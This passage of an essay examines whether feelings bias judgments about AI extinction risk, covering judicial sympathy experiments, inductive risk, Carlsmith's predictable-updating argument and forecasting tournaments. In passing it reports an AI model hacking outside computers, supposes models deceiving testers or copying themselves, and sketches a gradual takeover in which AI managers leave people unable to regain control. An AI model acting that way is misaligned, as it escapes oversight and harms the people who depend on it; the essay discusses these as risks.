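| A doctor's statement obtained after the arrest is a defence to possessing marijuana | 84% (accountant dying of cancer) | 54% (unemployed teenager with mild seizures) |
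| Strip-searching everyone who enters a jail is unconstitutional | 84% (student arrested at a protest) | 50% (armed robber) |
| Bankruptcy cancels a credit card debt | 52% (ran it up caring for a sick mother) | 32% (ran it up on holiday) |
| The court may use drugs found after a disputed drug test | 44% (marijuana) | 55% (heroin) |

The last difference was only marginally significant. In a sixth case, judges punished a polluter from another state more heavily than one from their own, with a median award of $1.5 million compared with $1 million.

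Wistrich and colleagues doubt that the judges meant to favour anyone. They think the judges reasoned in ordinary legal terms and didn't notice that sympathy was swaying their decisions. Most judges would probably have ruled the same way in either version, and the researchers conclude that feeling influences judges mainly when the law is unclear.

The researchers in these experiments did not measure what the judges felt, and the litigants differed in several ways at once. The debtor who cared for her mother, for example, may also have seemed less likely to be planning a fraud, which would be relevant. In an early version of the strip-search case, 60 appellate judges in Ohio leaned towards an armed robber over a nun, though the difference could be due to chance. In *Why Choose?*, Maroney accepts that the results are strong evidence of the affect heuristic. But she argues that they don't show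 how judges' emotions work more broadly, and that the choice between emotion and reason is a false one.

One result suggests a partial remedy. When the student sued on behalf of everyone the jail had searched, the share of judges who ruled for her fell from 84% to 65%, while the share who ruled for the robber hardly changed. The researchers suspect that suing for the whole group reminded judges of all the other prisoners their ruling would affect. Readers of an argument about a frightening AI agent could similarly ask whether it would convince them if the agent were dull.

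Both sets of experiments suggest that an AI assessor's sincere belief that she has put her feelings aside is weak evidence that she has. Evidence about human extinction also leaves more room for feelings to influence judgment than most statutes do. But none of the participants judged how likely AI is to cause harm, and irrelevant details may affect a verdict on pushing a hiker more than they affect an estimate of how fast AI will improve. The experiments also can't show whether philosophers overrate or underrate AI risk.

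### How much evidence is enough?

Evidence rarely makes a claim certain, so even someone whose moods never affected her judgement would have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk.

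Suppose a railway company has an AI signalling system that might cause a crash with a loss of 100. Extra checks would cost 1 and would certainly prevent the crash. If the probability of a crash is p, the expected loss without the checks is 100 × p, so the checks are worth carrying out when p is above 1%. This threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent.

| Cost of precaution | Loss averted | Precaution pays if the probability is above |
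|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 60 | 100 | 60% |

An engineer who is 97% sure that a system is safe can skip checks that carry a loss of 1 if the worst outcome is a delay with a loss of 2. With the same evidence, she should run them if the worst outcome is a crash with a loss of 100, because the 3% chance of a crash is above the 1% threshold at which the checks become worthwhile. If the checks would prevent only half of all crashes, that threshold rises to 2%.

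Two people can therefore agree that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and disagree about whether it is safe enough to develop. One may see a pause as a minor inconvenience, while the other thinks of patients who would die waiting for new treatments. The phrase "little need" in the Argument from Human Frailty involves a similar, unstated judgement about how much remaining risk is acceptable. Swoboda and colleagues also note that humanity may get only one chance to respond correctly to superintelligence. If so, false reassurance would be unusually harmful, and precautions would be justified at a lower probability of catastrophe.

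This doesn't justify raising the probability itself, as the engineer who lay awake worrying about the water supply mistakenly did. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy argue that work on superintelligence should start at once because of the danger of being too late. That is a reason to prepare even if superintelligence is probably a long way off, but not evidence that it will arrive soon.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject claims; they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. A philosopher could likewise report a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe and leave voters and governments to decide whether that is too high.

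But someone who reports a probability has already had to decide what counts as evidence. Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, pointed out that scientists make such choices throughout their work, for example when they classify an unclear tissue sample. Suppose the railway's engineers simulate the signalling system's working life 2,000 times. Ten runs clearly end in a crash, and the engineers can't agree whether another 20 do. If they leave out the unclear runs, the probability is 0.5% and the company can skip the extra checks. If they count them as crashes, it is 1.5% and the company should pay for the checks. The engineers can't tell from the data how to treat the unclear runs, so they have to consider which mistake would be worse.

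They could report both figures, explain the difference and leave this choice to the company, so Jeffrey's advice is still useful. But they can't report every choice they made, so they have to decide which ones the company needs to know about. Philosophers who estimate the chance of extinction make even more of these choices, such as whether to count a nuclear war that AI helped start.

### Luciano Floridi's dark room

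In his 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi tried to calm people down. He compared the future of AI to a dark room in an unknown building, where people could panic about monsters or turn on the light and avoid bumping into the furniture. Nine years later, Jack Clark used almost the same image, but the creatures in his version were real.

Floridi described two rival faiths, the Church of Singularitarians, who believe in runaway machine intelligence, and the Church of AItheists, who don't believe in true AI at all. He thought both were mistaken, and that good philosophy is nearly always in "the boring middle". But he still called true AI "utterly implausible". His reason was that nobody had any idea how to begin engineering it, partly because people understand so little about their own brains. He concluded that people should not lose sleep over it but attend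 to the actual problems that smart technologies were causing. His example of the state of AI was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to praise Hitler within 16 hours.

Some of his writing on the subject was more mocking than neutral. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, he agreed with Stephen Hawking that full AI could end the human race, but added that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse could too. *Ultraintelligent Machines*, another version of the 2016 essay, says that current and foreseeable technology has the intelligence of an abacus, "i.e., zero".

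AI has not ended the human race, so events haven't refuted the advice to sleep soundly, but they have undermined Floridi's reason for it. Engineers have since built systems that write, program and reason, and they did so without first working out how the brain does these things. By August 2026 a commenter on a philosophy blog could mention "the recent deluge of AI-proved mathematical results" in passing. An OpenAI model also hacked outside computers in the Hugging Face incident, which an abacus could not have done.

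Floridi can still say that none of this is true AI, if true AI has to understand what it is doing. A lecture announcement from Moritz College of Law, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes his more recent view that AI is a new kind of agency, able to solve problems and have serious consequences without understanding or genuine reasoning. This view is much less reassuring than his 2016 essay, because when an AI system breaks into people's computers, they lose just as much whether or not it understands what it is doing.

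Floridi erred partly in his inference, because the fact that nobody knows how to build something is weak evidence that nobody will soon find out. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy list a similar argument among sceptics' errors, under the heading "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". Floridi also didn't say what probability he meant by "utterly implausible". At one chance in a million, worrying would have been a waste of time for most people, but at one in 50, a precaution costing 1% of the potential loss would have been well worth taking.

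### Embarrassment and enthusiasm

Feelings can also affect which arguments people write down. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer described how this happened among AI researchers. More than once, early researchers promised too much, and the field lost funding and respect when their programs failed on real problems. Those who stayed learned to be careful, and some stopped calling their work AI. By 2016, according to Conitzer, they thought they should avoid anything that looked like unsubstantiated hype "at all costs".

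That year Nick Bostrom spoke about superintelligence at a major AI conference in Phoenix. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave him credibility he didn't deserve. On a panel afterwards, Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute, got supportive laughs when he pointed out that the talk contained no data, though he admitted that the nature of the problem made this unavoidable.

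Researchers had other reasons besides embarrassment for avoiding the subject. Many thought that important components of superintelligence were still missing, and they had seen machines master chess without becoming good at much else. But Conitzer noted that most of them had dismissed the line of research that led to deep learning, the method behind the most impressive recent results. He concluded that the people who knew most about AI shouldn't be complacent. He had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, but his account of what embarrassed his colleagues doesn't depend on Bostrom being right.

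By 2025 the gap in the academic literature was on the sceptical side. Swoboda and colleagues found plenty of scepticism about existential risk in the media but hardly any rigorous academic work defending it, so they chose to examine sceptical arguments. Philosophers can't find such a gap, whatever its cause, by checking the premises of the arguments they already have.

In August 2026 philosophers quarrelled about enthusiasm for AI. Dan Kaufman, in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, a post on Brian Leiter's philosophy blog, attacked colleagues who use AI in their research. He accused them of "fawning and fainting over AI like a bunch of star struck groupies". As evidence, he said that philosophers had stopped taking functionalism seriously until excitement about AI revived it. Functionalism is the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what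 it is made of, so it allows that a machine could have a mind.

Several commenters replied that philosophers had never abandoned functionalism. One listed major work on it from the decades before chatbots, and another recalled that it had been the most popular theory of mind in a survey of philosophers. If they are right, excitement about AI can't explain why philosophers take the theory seriously, though it may have persuaded a few of them.

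Kaufman also argued that philosophy is more like literature than science. He thought it expresses a particular person's outlook and will never produce a body of agreed truths, so it matters who wrote an argument and how they wrote it. Some commenters agreed. Another replied that philosophers once debated whether matter is made of atoms, and that the question seems unphilosophical now only because science has answered it.

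The quarrel was mostly about using AI for research, not about whether AI is dangerous. But if Kaufman is right about philosophy in general, philosophers should not try to remove their own outlook from an assessment of AI. This is more plausible for questions about what makes a life worth living than for whether an AI system will escape human control, because the latter does not depend on anyone's outlook.

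### Which kind of bracketing survives

An assessment of AI has to consider the stakes, because how much evidence is enough depends on them. Writing it in neutral language doesn't make its conclusions independent of feeling. Strict bracketing, where the conclusion doesn't depend on a feeling, is still a reasonable aim for the logic of an argument and the probabilities of its premises. The experiments suggest that one person can't achieve this just by trying hard, so it works better as a test that other people carry out.

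Suppose a philosopher has written out an argument that AI will probably cause human extinction. She could ask colleagues who are frightened of AI and colleagues who are excited about it how probable each premise is. She could reverse the order of the premises for a random half of them. She could also describe the same risk to a random half as a 10% chance that humanity dies out, and to the rest as a 90% chance that it survives. If order or wording changes the answers, they depend on something other than the evidence. If the frightened and excited groups disagree, she should check whether they have read different evidence before she blames their feelings. She could then ask separately how bad extinction would be and what people would have to give up to prevent it, since their feelings may help to show what matters to them.

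The test would miss a mistake that all her colleagues share, and it can't detect an argument that everyone was too embarrassed to write.

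## Should a gut feeling about AI outweigh an argument?

Some people read an argument that AI could cause human extinction, find nothing wrong with it, and feel no fear. Months later a company releases a new model that is about as good as they expected, and suddenly they are afraid. Bengio also became afraid long after he had understood the argument, but he had a reason to, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had done better than he expected. Someone who correctly predicted the new model doesn't have that reason, so she was either too calm before or is too frightened now.

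In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls that when he first heard about AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and took the argument seriously, but the danger still didn't feel real. He could picture nuclear war as charred cities and a pandemic as hazmat suits, but he had to ask someone at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how to picture AI killing people, and they suggested "whirling knives".

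### Why Carlsmith stopped relying on his calm

At first Carlsmith treated his lack of fear as evidence against the argument. He thought a person's "gut", meaning what she expects and feels without reasoning, could be wiser than her explicit beliefs. He still thinks that anyone who claims to believe in a danger but doesn't feel or act as if it exists should wonder why. But he now gives his own calm less weight, because people often stay calm about things they know are coming.

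Young men who volunteer for a war may acknowledge that the trenches will be horrible and that some of their friends will die, but surrounded by flags and proud relatives, they don't feel it until they get there. Similarly, everyone knows that they will die, but a patient may feel calm about it until a doctor shows her the scans, and that calm is not evidence that she won't die.

Carlsmith's third example is language models. He had expected them to improve quickly, yet part of him was surprised when he tried one of the latest. He had used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but had never pictured a much smarter version that people could talk to. He also read about an experiment in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. It made him feel more inclined to believe he lives in a simulation, although a year earlier he would have thought such an experiment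 very likely.

The examples of war and death show that calm is weak evidence that something won't happen, but not that fear is good evidence that it will. The volunteer and the patient already had the facts roughly right and mostly gained a sense of how bad they were, which belongs in the badness column of the water company's table. The language model example is more relevant to probability, because Carlsmith's feelings lagged behind a correct forecast. But that forecast was about how capable AI would become, not whether it would kill anyone.

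### How much more worried should a person expect to become?

Carlsmith uses probability theory to test whether someone's calm today is consistent with the fear she expects to feel later. Suppose a woman is 99% sure that her candidate has won an election and is about to read the result in a newspaper. Her credence will almost certainly rise to 100%, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall to 0. Weighted by their likelihood, these two credences average 99%, which is her credence now. If the average were higher, she would already have a reason to be more confident.

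Nesov, Ruby and colleagues write in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a low chance of strong evidence in the other.

This limits how much more worried a person can expect to become. Suppose the woman now thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and wonders whether she will ever put the chance at 10%.

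1. Let q be the chance that her credence ever reaches 10%. If it does, record it at that moment. If it never does, record her final credence.
2. The cases in which it reaches 10% add at least q × 10% to the average of the recorded credences.
3. The other cases add at least 0, because no credence is below 0.
4. The average has to equal today's 1%, so q × 10% is at most 1%, and q is at most 10%.

In general, the chance of a credence ever rising from p to x is at most p/x. Counting possible futures gives the same result. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, the woman thinks AI causes extinction in 10. Suppose she reached a credence of 10% in 200 of the 1,000. If that credence were right, extinction would follow in 20 of those 200, but she thinks it happens in only 10 futures overall. So she can reach 10% in at most 100 of the 1,000.

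| Credence in extinction now | Later credence | Highest chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.00002% | 1% | 1 in 50,000 |

The last row starts from an estimate that Carlsmith attributes to the philosopher David Thorstad, who has since called it too generous and doubts that such estimates make sense. Anyone who starts that low should think it almost impossible that trying an impressive chatbot will raise her estimate to 1%. If she already thought such a chatbot was more than 50% likely, its arrival should less than double her estimate.

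People who are nearly certain of catastrophe face a similar limit. Someone who gives extinction a 99.99% chance should think it at most 1% likely that she will ever drop to 99%. Pruss uses the same reasoning to work out how confident a person has to be to expect to stay confident. If confidence means a credence of at least 90%, the person needs to start at 99%. The woman who gives extinction a 1% chance is 99% confident that humanity will survive AI, so she just meets this standard.

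### Where Carlsmith's own estimate went wrong

In 2021 Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from misaligned AI, which pursues goals that its makers did not intend. He also gave a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then, which implied a risk of about 8% if they did. But when he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

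He illustrates the mistake with GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote. Suppose a man thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be alarmingly capable.

| How he judges the risk | Risk if GPT-6 is alarmingly capable | Risk if it isn't | Overall credence now |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a distance | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| As he would if he saw it | 50% | 10% | 42% |

If he expects to be at 50% when he sees an alarmingly capable GPT-6, and trusts that reaction, he should be at 42% already. If he stays at 18%, someone could in principle exploit the inconsistency. He might agree now that, if GPT-6 turns out to be alarmingly capable, he will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. At a risk of 20% the ticket is worth only $20, so this looks like a good deal. Once he has seen GPT-6, he thinks the ticket is worth $50 and still has to sell it for $30. (Collecting the winnings would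 be difficult.)

### When rising worry makes sense

A person can still reasonably expect to become more worried. Suppose an economist thinks there is an 80% chance that advanced AI will arrive by 2050, a 5% risk of human extinction if it does, and no risk if it doesn't. Her credence in extinction is 80% × 5%, or 4%. It will rise to 5% if the AI arrives, as she expects, and fall to 0 if it doesn't. The probability-weighted average is still 4% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 0%).

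She shouldn't move to 5% now, because that would ignore the one-in-five chance that the AI never arrives. A rise to 5% is as likely as the rule allows, since 4% divided by 5% is 80%. But the example doesn't justify every level of fear. She should think it at most 8% likely that she will ever reach 50%, so if the AI arrives on schedule and she jumps to 50%, its arrival alone doesn't explain the jump.

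The example assumes that nobody can tell before 2050 whether the AI will be dangerous. If tests can give early clues, people who think the risk is low should mostly expect the clues to reassure them. Carlsmith once overheard a worried colleague say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. This breaks the rule because, if catching a model deceiving its testers would make someone think catastrophe more likely, a test that could have caught deception but found none should make them think it less likely, if only slightly.

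Frequent changes of mind aren't suspicious in themselves. A calculation in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* implies that a credence that starts at 20% and moves one percentage point at a time takes an average of 1,600 moves to reach 0% or 100%. Repeated swings between the same two values are harder to defend. The chance of rising from 20% to 30% is at most two-thirds, and the chance of then falling back to 20% is at most seven-eighths, so the chance of making this round trip ten times is below 0.5%.

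Someone whose estimate of AI risk is 30% after every bad night and 20% after every good one is probably not following the evidence. Carlsmith says his own concern varies from day to day. The AI researcher Katja Grace suggested to him that people may be able to keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that different parts come to mind at different times. If so, averaging estimates from several days might work better than trusting today's.

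### Is tomorrow's fear evidence today?

The rule applies only to people who expect to respond sensibly to what they learn. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, under which people should treat their future selves as experts. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, discusses cases in which this is bad advice. In one, borrowed from David Christensen, a drug makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she will take the drug tonight has no reason to believe this afternoon that she can fly. In another, a friend is eloquent enough to convince anyone that he knows how a coin landed, whether he does or not.

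Briggs concludes that the Reflection principle applies only to people who are certain they will update correctly on true evidence, though people who are nearly certain should come close to following it. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to critics who mostly told stories like that of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would impair his judgment.

A woman who expects next year's AI model to terrify her has to decide whether seeing it will give her evidence, as reading a newspaper would, or just frighten her, as a drug could. Carlsmith accepts that future fear can be worthless as evidence. For example, a man with a flying phobia may know that he will think a crash is likely once he is on board, but he shouldn't think so beforehand. With AI, Carlsmith tends to trust his future self, who will have seen much more. He would also defer to a future self who was less afraid.

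One way to decide is to list what she will learn from the new model that she can't predict now. If it unexpectedly copies itself to another computer, she will have new evidence. If it does only what she predicted, but in a charming human voice, she will have hardly any, so her credence should be the same before and after. If they differ, she can't use the rule to work out which one is wrong. She may have failed to use what she already knew, as Carlsmith thinks he did, or the voice may have affected her like the drug.

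An old estimate shouldn't stop anyone from giving a new one. Someone who once gave extinction a 0.1% chance, and now thinks the evidence supports 10%, should say 10%, even though her old estimate implied that she should be 99% sure she would never go that high. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" in such cases. He suspects that embarrassment and group loyalty do more to stop people from changing their minds than respect for their old calculations does.

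A single number may also be more precise than the evidence supports. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, points out that there is little empirical evidence behind probabilities of an AI catastrophe, and recommends other ways to handle uncertainty. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. If an assessor's evidence about AI is like this, she could report a range and say what would narrow it. Her feelings might shift her estimate within that range without her noticing, because every figure in it fits her evidence.

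### When a gut feeling deserves weight

A gut feeling may reflect a flaw that a person can't yet put into words. An accountant who has read thousands of company reports may feel uneasy about one of them an hour before she finds the missing debt. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein conclude that the likely quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. The accountant's unease is likely to be reliable because company reports follow patterns and she has often found out which reports were misleading.

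Nobody has had practice predicting human extinction. A feeling that life will go on as normal comes from a lifetime in which it did, and it would be just as strong the day before a catastrophe. But some people have had plenty of practice with arguments. A philosopher who has seen hundreds of clever proofs fail may have a trained sense that something is wrong with an argument for AI takeover, even if her sense of how the century will end is worthless. An engineer who tests AI systems every day may also be good at noticing when a result is too good to be true.

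It can also be reasonable to distrust one's own reasoning. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), Scott Alexander describes his response to eccentric theories of ancient history. Even when he cannot fault an argument, he refuses to change his mind, because false arguments in this field sound just as convincing to him as true ones. If so, finding an argument convincing gives him no evidence that it is true.

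How much a convincing argument should change a person's mind depends on how well she can tell good arguments from bad. Suppose a reader gives a strange conclusion a 2% chance and then finds an argument for it convincing. If she is convinced by 90% of sound arguments and 90% of unsound ones, she should stay at 2%. If only 45% of unsound arguments convince her, the odds double and she should move to about 4%. Even a 4% chance of a harm as large as human extinction may justify expensive precautions.

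Pinker's suspicion of long chains of assumptions also has some basis. If an argument has six steps, and each is 85% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is only 38%, though no single step looks doubtful. On some days Carlsmith himself finds it oddly specific to suppose that AI systems will have long-term goals, seek power, deceive people and then rise up together. Reassuring arguments can have just as many steps, for example when they assume that people will notice the danger in time, agree about it, and stop every company from going ahead.

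A person who feels that an argument is wrong can treat the feeling as a reason to look for a flaw. She can ask which step makes her most uneasy and what would have to be true for that step to fail. If she finds a flaw, she can rely on that instead of the feeling. If she searches carefully and finds nothing, she should give the feeling less weight, but perhaps still some, because she may not have known where to look.

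### A failure of imagination

Carlsmith treats the gap between people's reasoned beliefs and their gut feelings mainly as a failure to update properly, but people may first have failed to imagine what they claim to believe. For example, Richard Ngo and colleagues argue in technical terms that AI systems may learn to exploit flaws in their training, form broad goals of their own and seek power. A reader can agree with every step without picturing anything that would happen in an office or on a street.

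A story can supply the details. Companies might first let AI systems handle customer complaints, then write most of their software, then run whole firms. Each system does slightly the wrong thing, and people correct the mistakes they notice. Eventually most firms trade with each other through AI managers that supervise other AI systems, and people find they no longer have a practical way to take back control.

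A vivid story about AI risk may bring a reader's feelings into line with her beliefs, but it can also take them too far. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to be true, because the story is accurate only if all its details are. She can correct for this by imagining an alternative in as much detail. For example, she could picture AI managers who try to make a supermarket profitable much as human managers do, without seeking unlimited power, because their makers trained them to behave that way. Picturing both stories makes her less likely to mistake vividness for evidence, but she still needs a reason to expect one more than the other, such as evidence about what goals AI systems learn.

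### When alarm keeps a belief going

Fear can also sustain a belief that it didn't create. Some people who have recovered from despair about AI describe a loop that resembles addiction. A person has some dread or pain that may have nothing to do with AI, and thinking hard about AI distracts her from it. As she thinks, she finds more reasons for alarm, which keep her body tense, and the tension makes catastrophe seem more real.

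Some writers suggest that a person alarmed about AI ask whether her survival depends on what she does in the next few minutes. A racing heart prepares the body to fight or run, so if she doesn't need to act that soon, her body is reacting to a situation she isn't in. They advise her to notice what she feels in her body before she looks for another argument. They don't conclude that AI is safe, and they accept that the arguments for danger may be correct.

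Many people don't fit this description. Some who expect AI to kill everyone say they have never felt anything like it, and one researcher who tried to picture the end of the world felt calm sadness instead of panic.

The test also proves less than it seems to. Suppose someone has locked a man in a room without water, and the door has a five-digit code. Trying all 100,000 codes at one per second would take almost 28 hours. He is in mortal danger and his fear is fitting, even though his survival doesn't depend on the next few minutes and a pounding heart won't help him try the codes.

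Critics add that the diagnosis is too easy to make, since anyone could say the same of a person who worries about climate change or a football team, whether or not the worry was warranted. Whoever makes it would need to show that the person's confidence in her belief depends on her alarm. She could write down her estimate of the risk today, then make a second estimate after a calm month in which she had learned nothing new. If the figure dropped from 60% to 30%, alarm had probably raised the first estimate, or calm had lowered the second.

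People who recognise themselves in the loop can do something about AI before they escape it completely. A researcher can run a useful experiment while still learning to notice when she is deciding out of fear. Waiting until she has resolved all her fears could become another way of avoiding the problem.

### What it can cost to feel the danger

In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply to Carlsmith, a student named Nathan writes that about six months earlier he had realised at gut level that he would die one day, probably sooner than he would like, and that his beliefs about existential risk from AI had begun to feel real too. He became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work, put off his exams and failed to properly run his university's group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He also cared less about helping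 others and more about protecting himself.

He examined his beliefs about AI much more closely and thinks his views on AI safety improved somewhat. But he judges that the gain was small and not worth it.

Nathan gives reasons why other people might fare better than he did. He has a history of obsessive rumination, and other difficulties in his life had probably made him more vulnerable to depression. He had also always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel, so he had little to gain from feeling them. Someone who agrees that a danger is serious but never acts on it might gain more.

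Carlsmith replied that how to handle such feelings in practice and what they reveal about the truth are separate questions, and that both matter. He had already warned in his essay that making a catastrophe vivid isn't always productive. The two questions were hard to separate in Nathan's case, because Nathan also found that he thought less clearly and became worse at comparing causes. On balance, he thinks that feeling his beliefs made him worse at judging what was true.

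He advises some people to keep their estimate of AI risk but stop trying to feel it, as he has done with animal welfare. He doesn't advise anyone to adopt a more optimistic estimate for the sake of their health.

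## Does detachment make people more accurate about AI, and what does it cost?

Nathan decided that feeling the danger of AI had made him worse at judging it. If other people are like him, detachment (reducing the influence of feeling on judgement) should make forecasts about AI more accurate. The closest thing to a test is to compare AI specialists with people who have a record of forecasting well.

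### Superforecasters as a stand-in

Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency paid for tournaments in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's team called its most accurate 2% "superforecasters". Others have since qualified through strong results on a public website, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which also cites evidence that superforecasters stayed accurate for several years and so weren't just lucky.

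Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened, make a numerical forecast, and adjust it in small steps as news arrives. They later learn how accurate they were. Someone who raises her estimates whenever she is frightened will score badly over a hundred questions, so this routine should remove some of the effects of emotion.

But comparing superforecasters with specialists doesn't isolate the effect of detachment, because nobody selected superforecasters for detachment and they aren't neutral about AI. In spring 2026, 70% of them expected AI to have a good effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of AI experts and 42% of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

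### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists. They estimated the chances of various disasters, explained their reasoning to teammates and could win money for persuading others. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts. "Catastrophe" means that AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

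| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI specialists thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Few people changed their minds in four months of discussion, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

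Differences other than emotion could also explain the gap between the specialists and the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts on all subjects had been to an effective altruism meet-up, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement have worried about AI for years. They may have picked up that worry from each other, or they may have joined because the arguments about AI risk had already convinced them.

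People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats, which may reflect temperament. An anxious person might answer this way, but so might someone who has concluded that modern societies are fragile. A reader of the announcement suggested giving participants a personality test that covered neuroticism, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

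Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that fear of embarrassment may have influenced forecasts. People who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This could be because people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of embarrassment, or because these forecasters thought AI would become dangerous only when it was much more capable. The first explanation could apply to sceptics too, since they run just as little risk of embarrassment when forecasting for 2100.

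Since nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, the tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of AI specialists, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% among the specialists overall. But that fifth was only five people, and predicting opinions is a different skill from predicting events. The superforecasters did better than the experts only because they were better at predicting each other, and many of them had been discussing forecasts together for years.

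### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four about how well AI would do in particular tests and competitions. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
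|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Still, anyone who had deferred to the superforecasters because they seemed level-headed would have been less prepared for those advances.

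The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, but the superforecasters' error was about half as large. A habit of expecting slow change would explain both results, since it improves forecasts about technologies that develop more slowly than hoped but makes them worse for one that advances quickly. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

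Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Formulas are completely detached, but these did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Neither formula is useful for predicting an event without precedent.

AI systems are another possible source of unemotional forecasts, at least on the surface. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that 17 entries had overtaken superforecasters on questions drawn from datasets, and that one had also overtaken them on questions from prediction markets. But AI systems learn from human writing and may reproduce any fear or enthusiasm in it. Like superforecasters, they have also been shown to be accurate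 only on questions that are answered soon.

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and short-term events that can stand in for long-term ones are hard to find.

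### Eight weeks with the other side

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test of their rival predictions together. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) describe it in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* as a way to break deadlocked debates. The institute tried a version of it in April and May 2023, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all specialists, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists.

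In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the median sceptic reported spending 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. Participants read, argued on video calls, and tried to identify events that could happen before 2030 and would change their minds.

| Question | Worried group | Sceptical group |
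|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Some very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The groups barely converged, and some of the movement came from events outside the project. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

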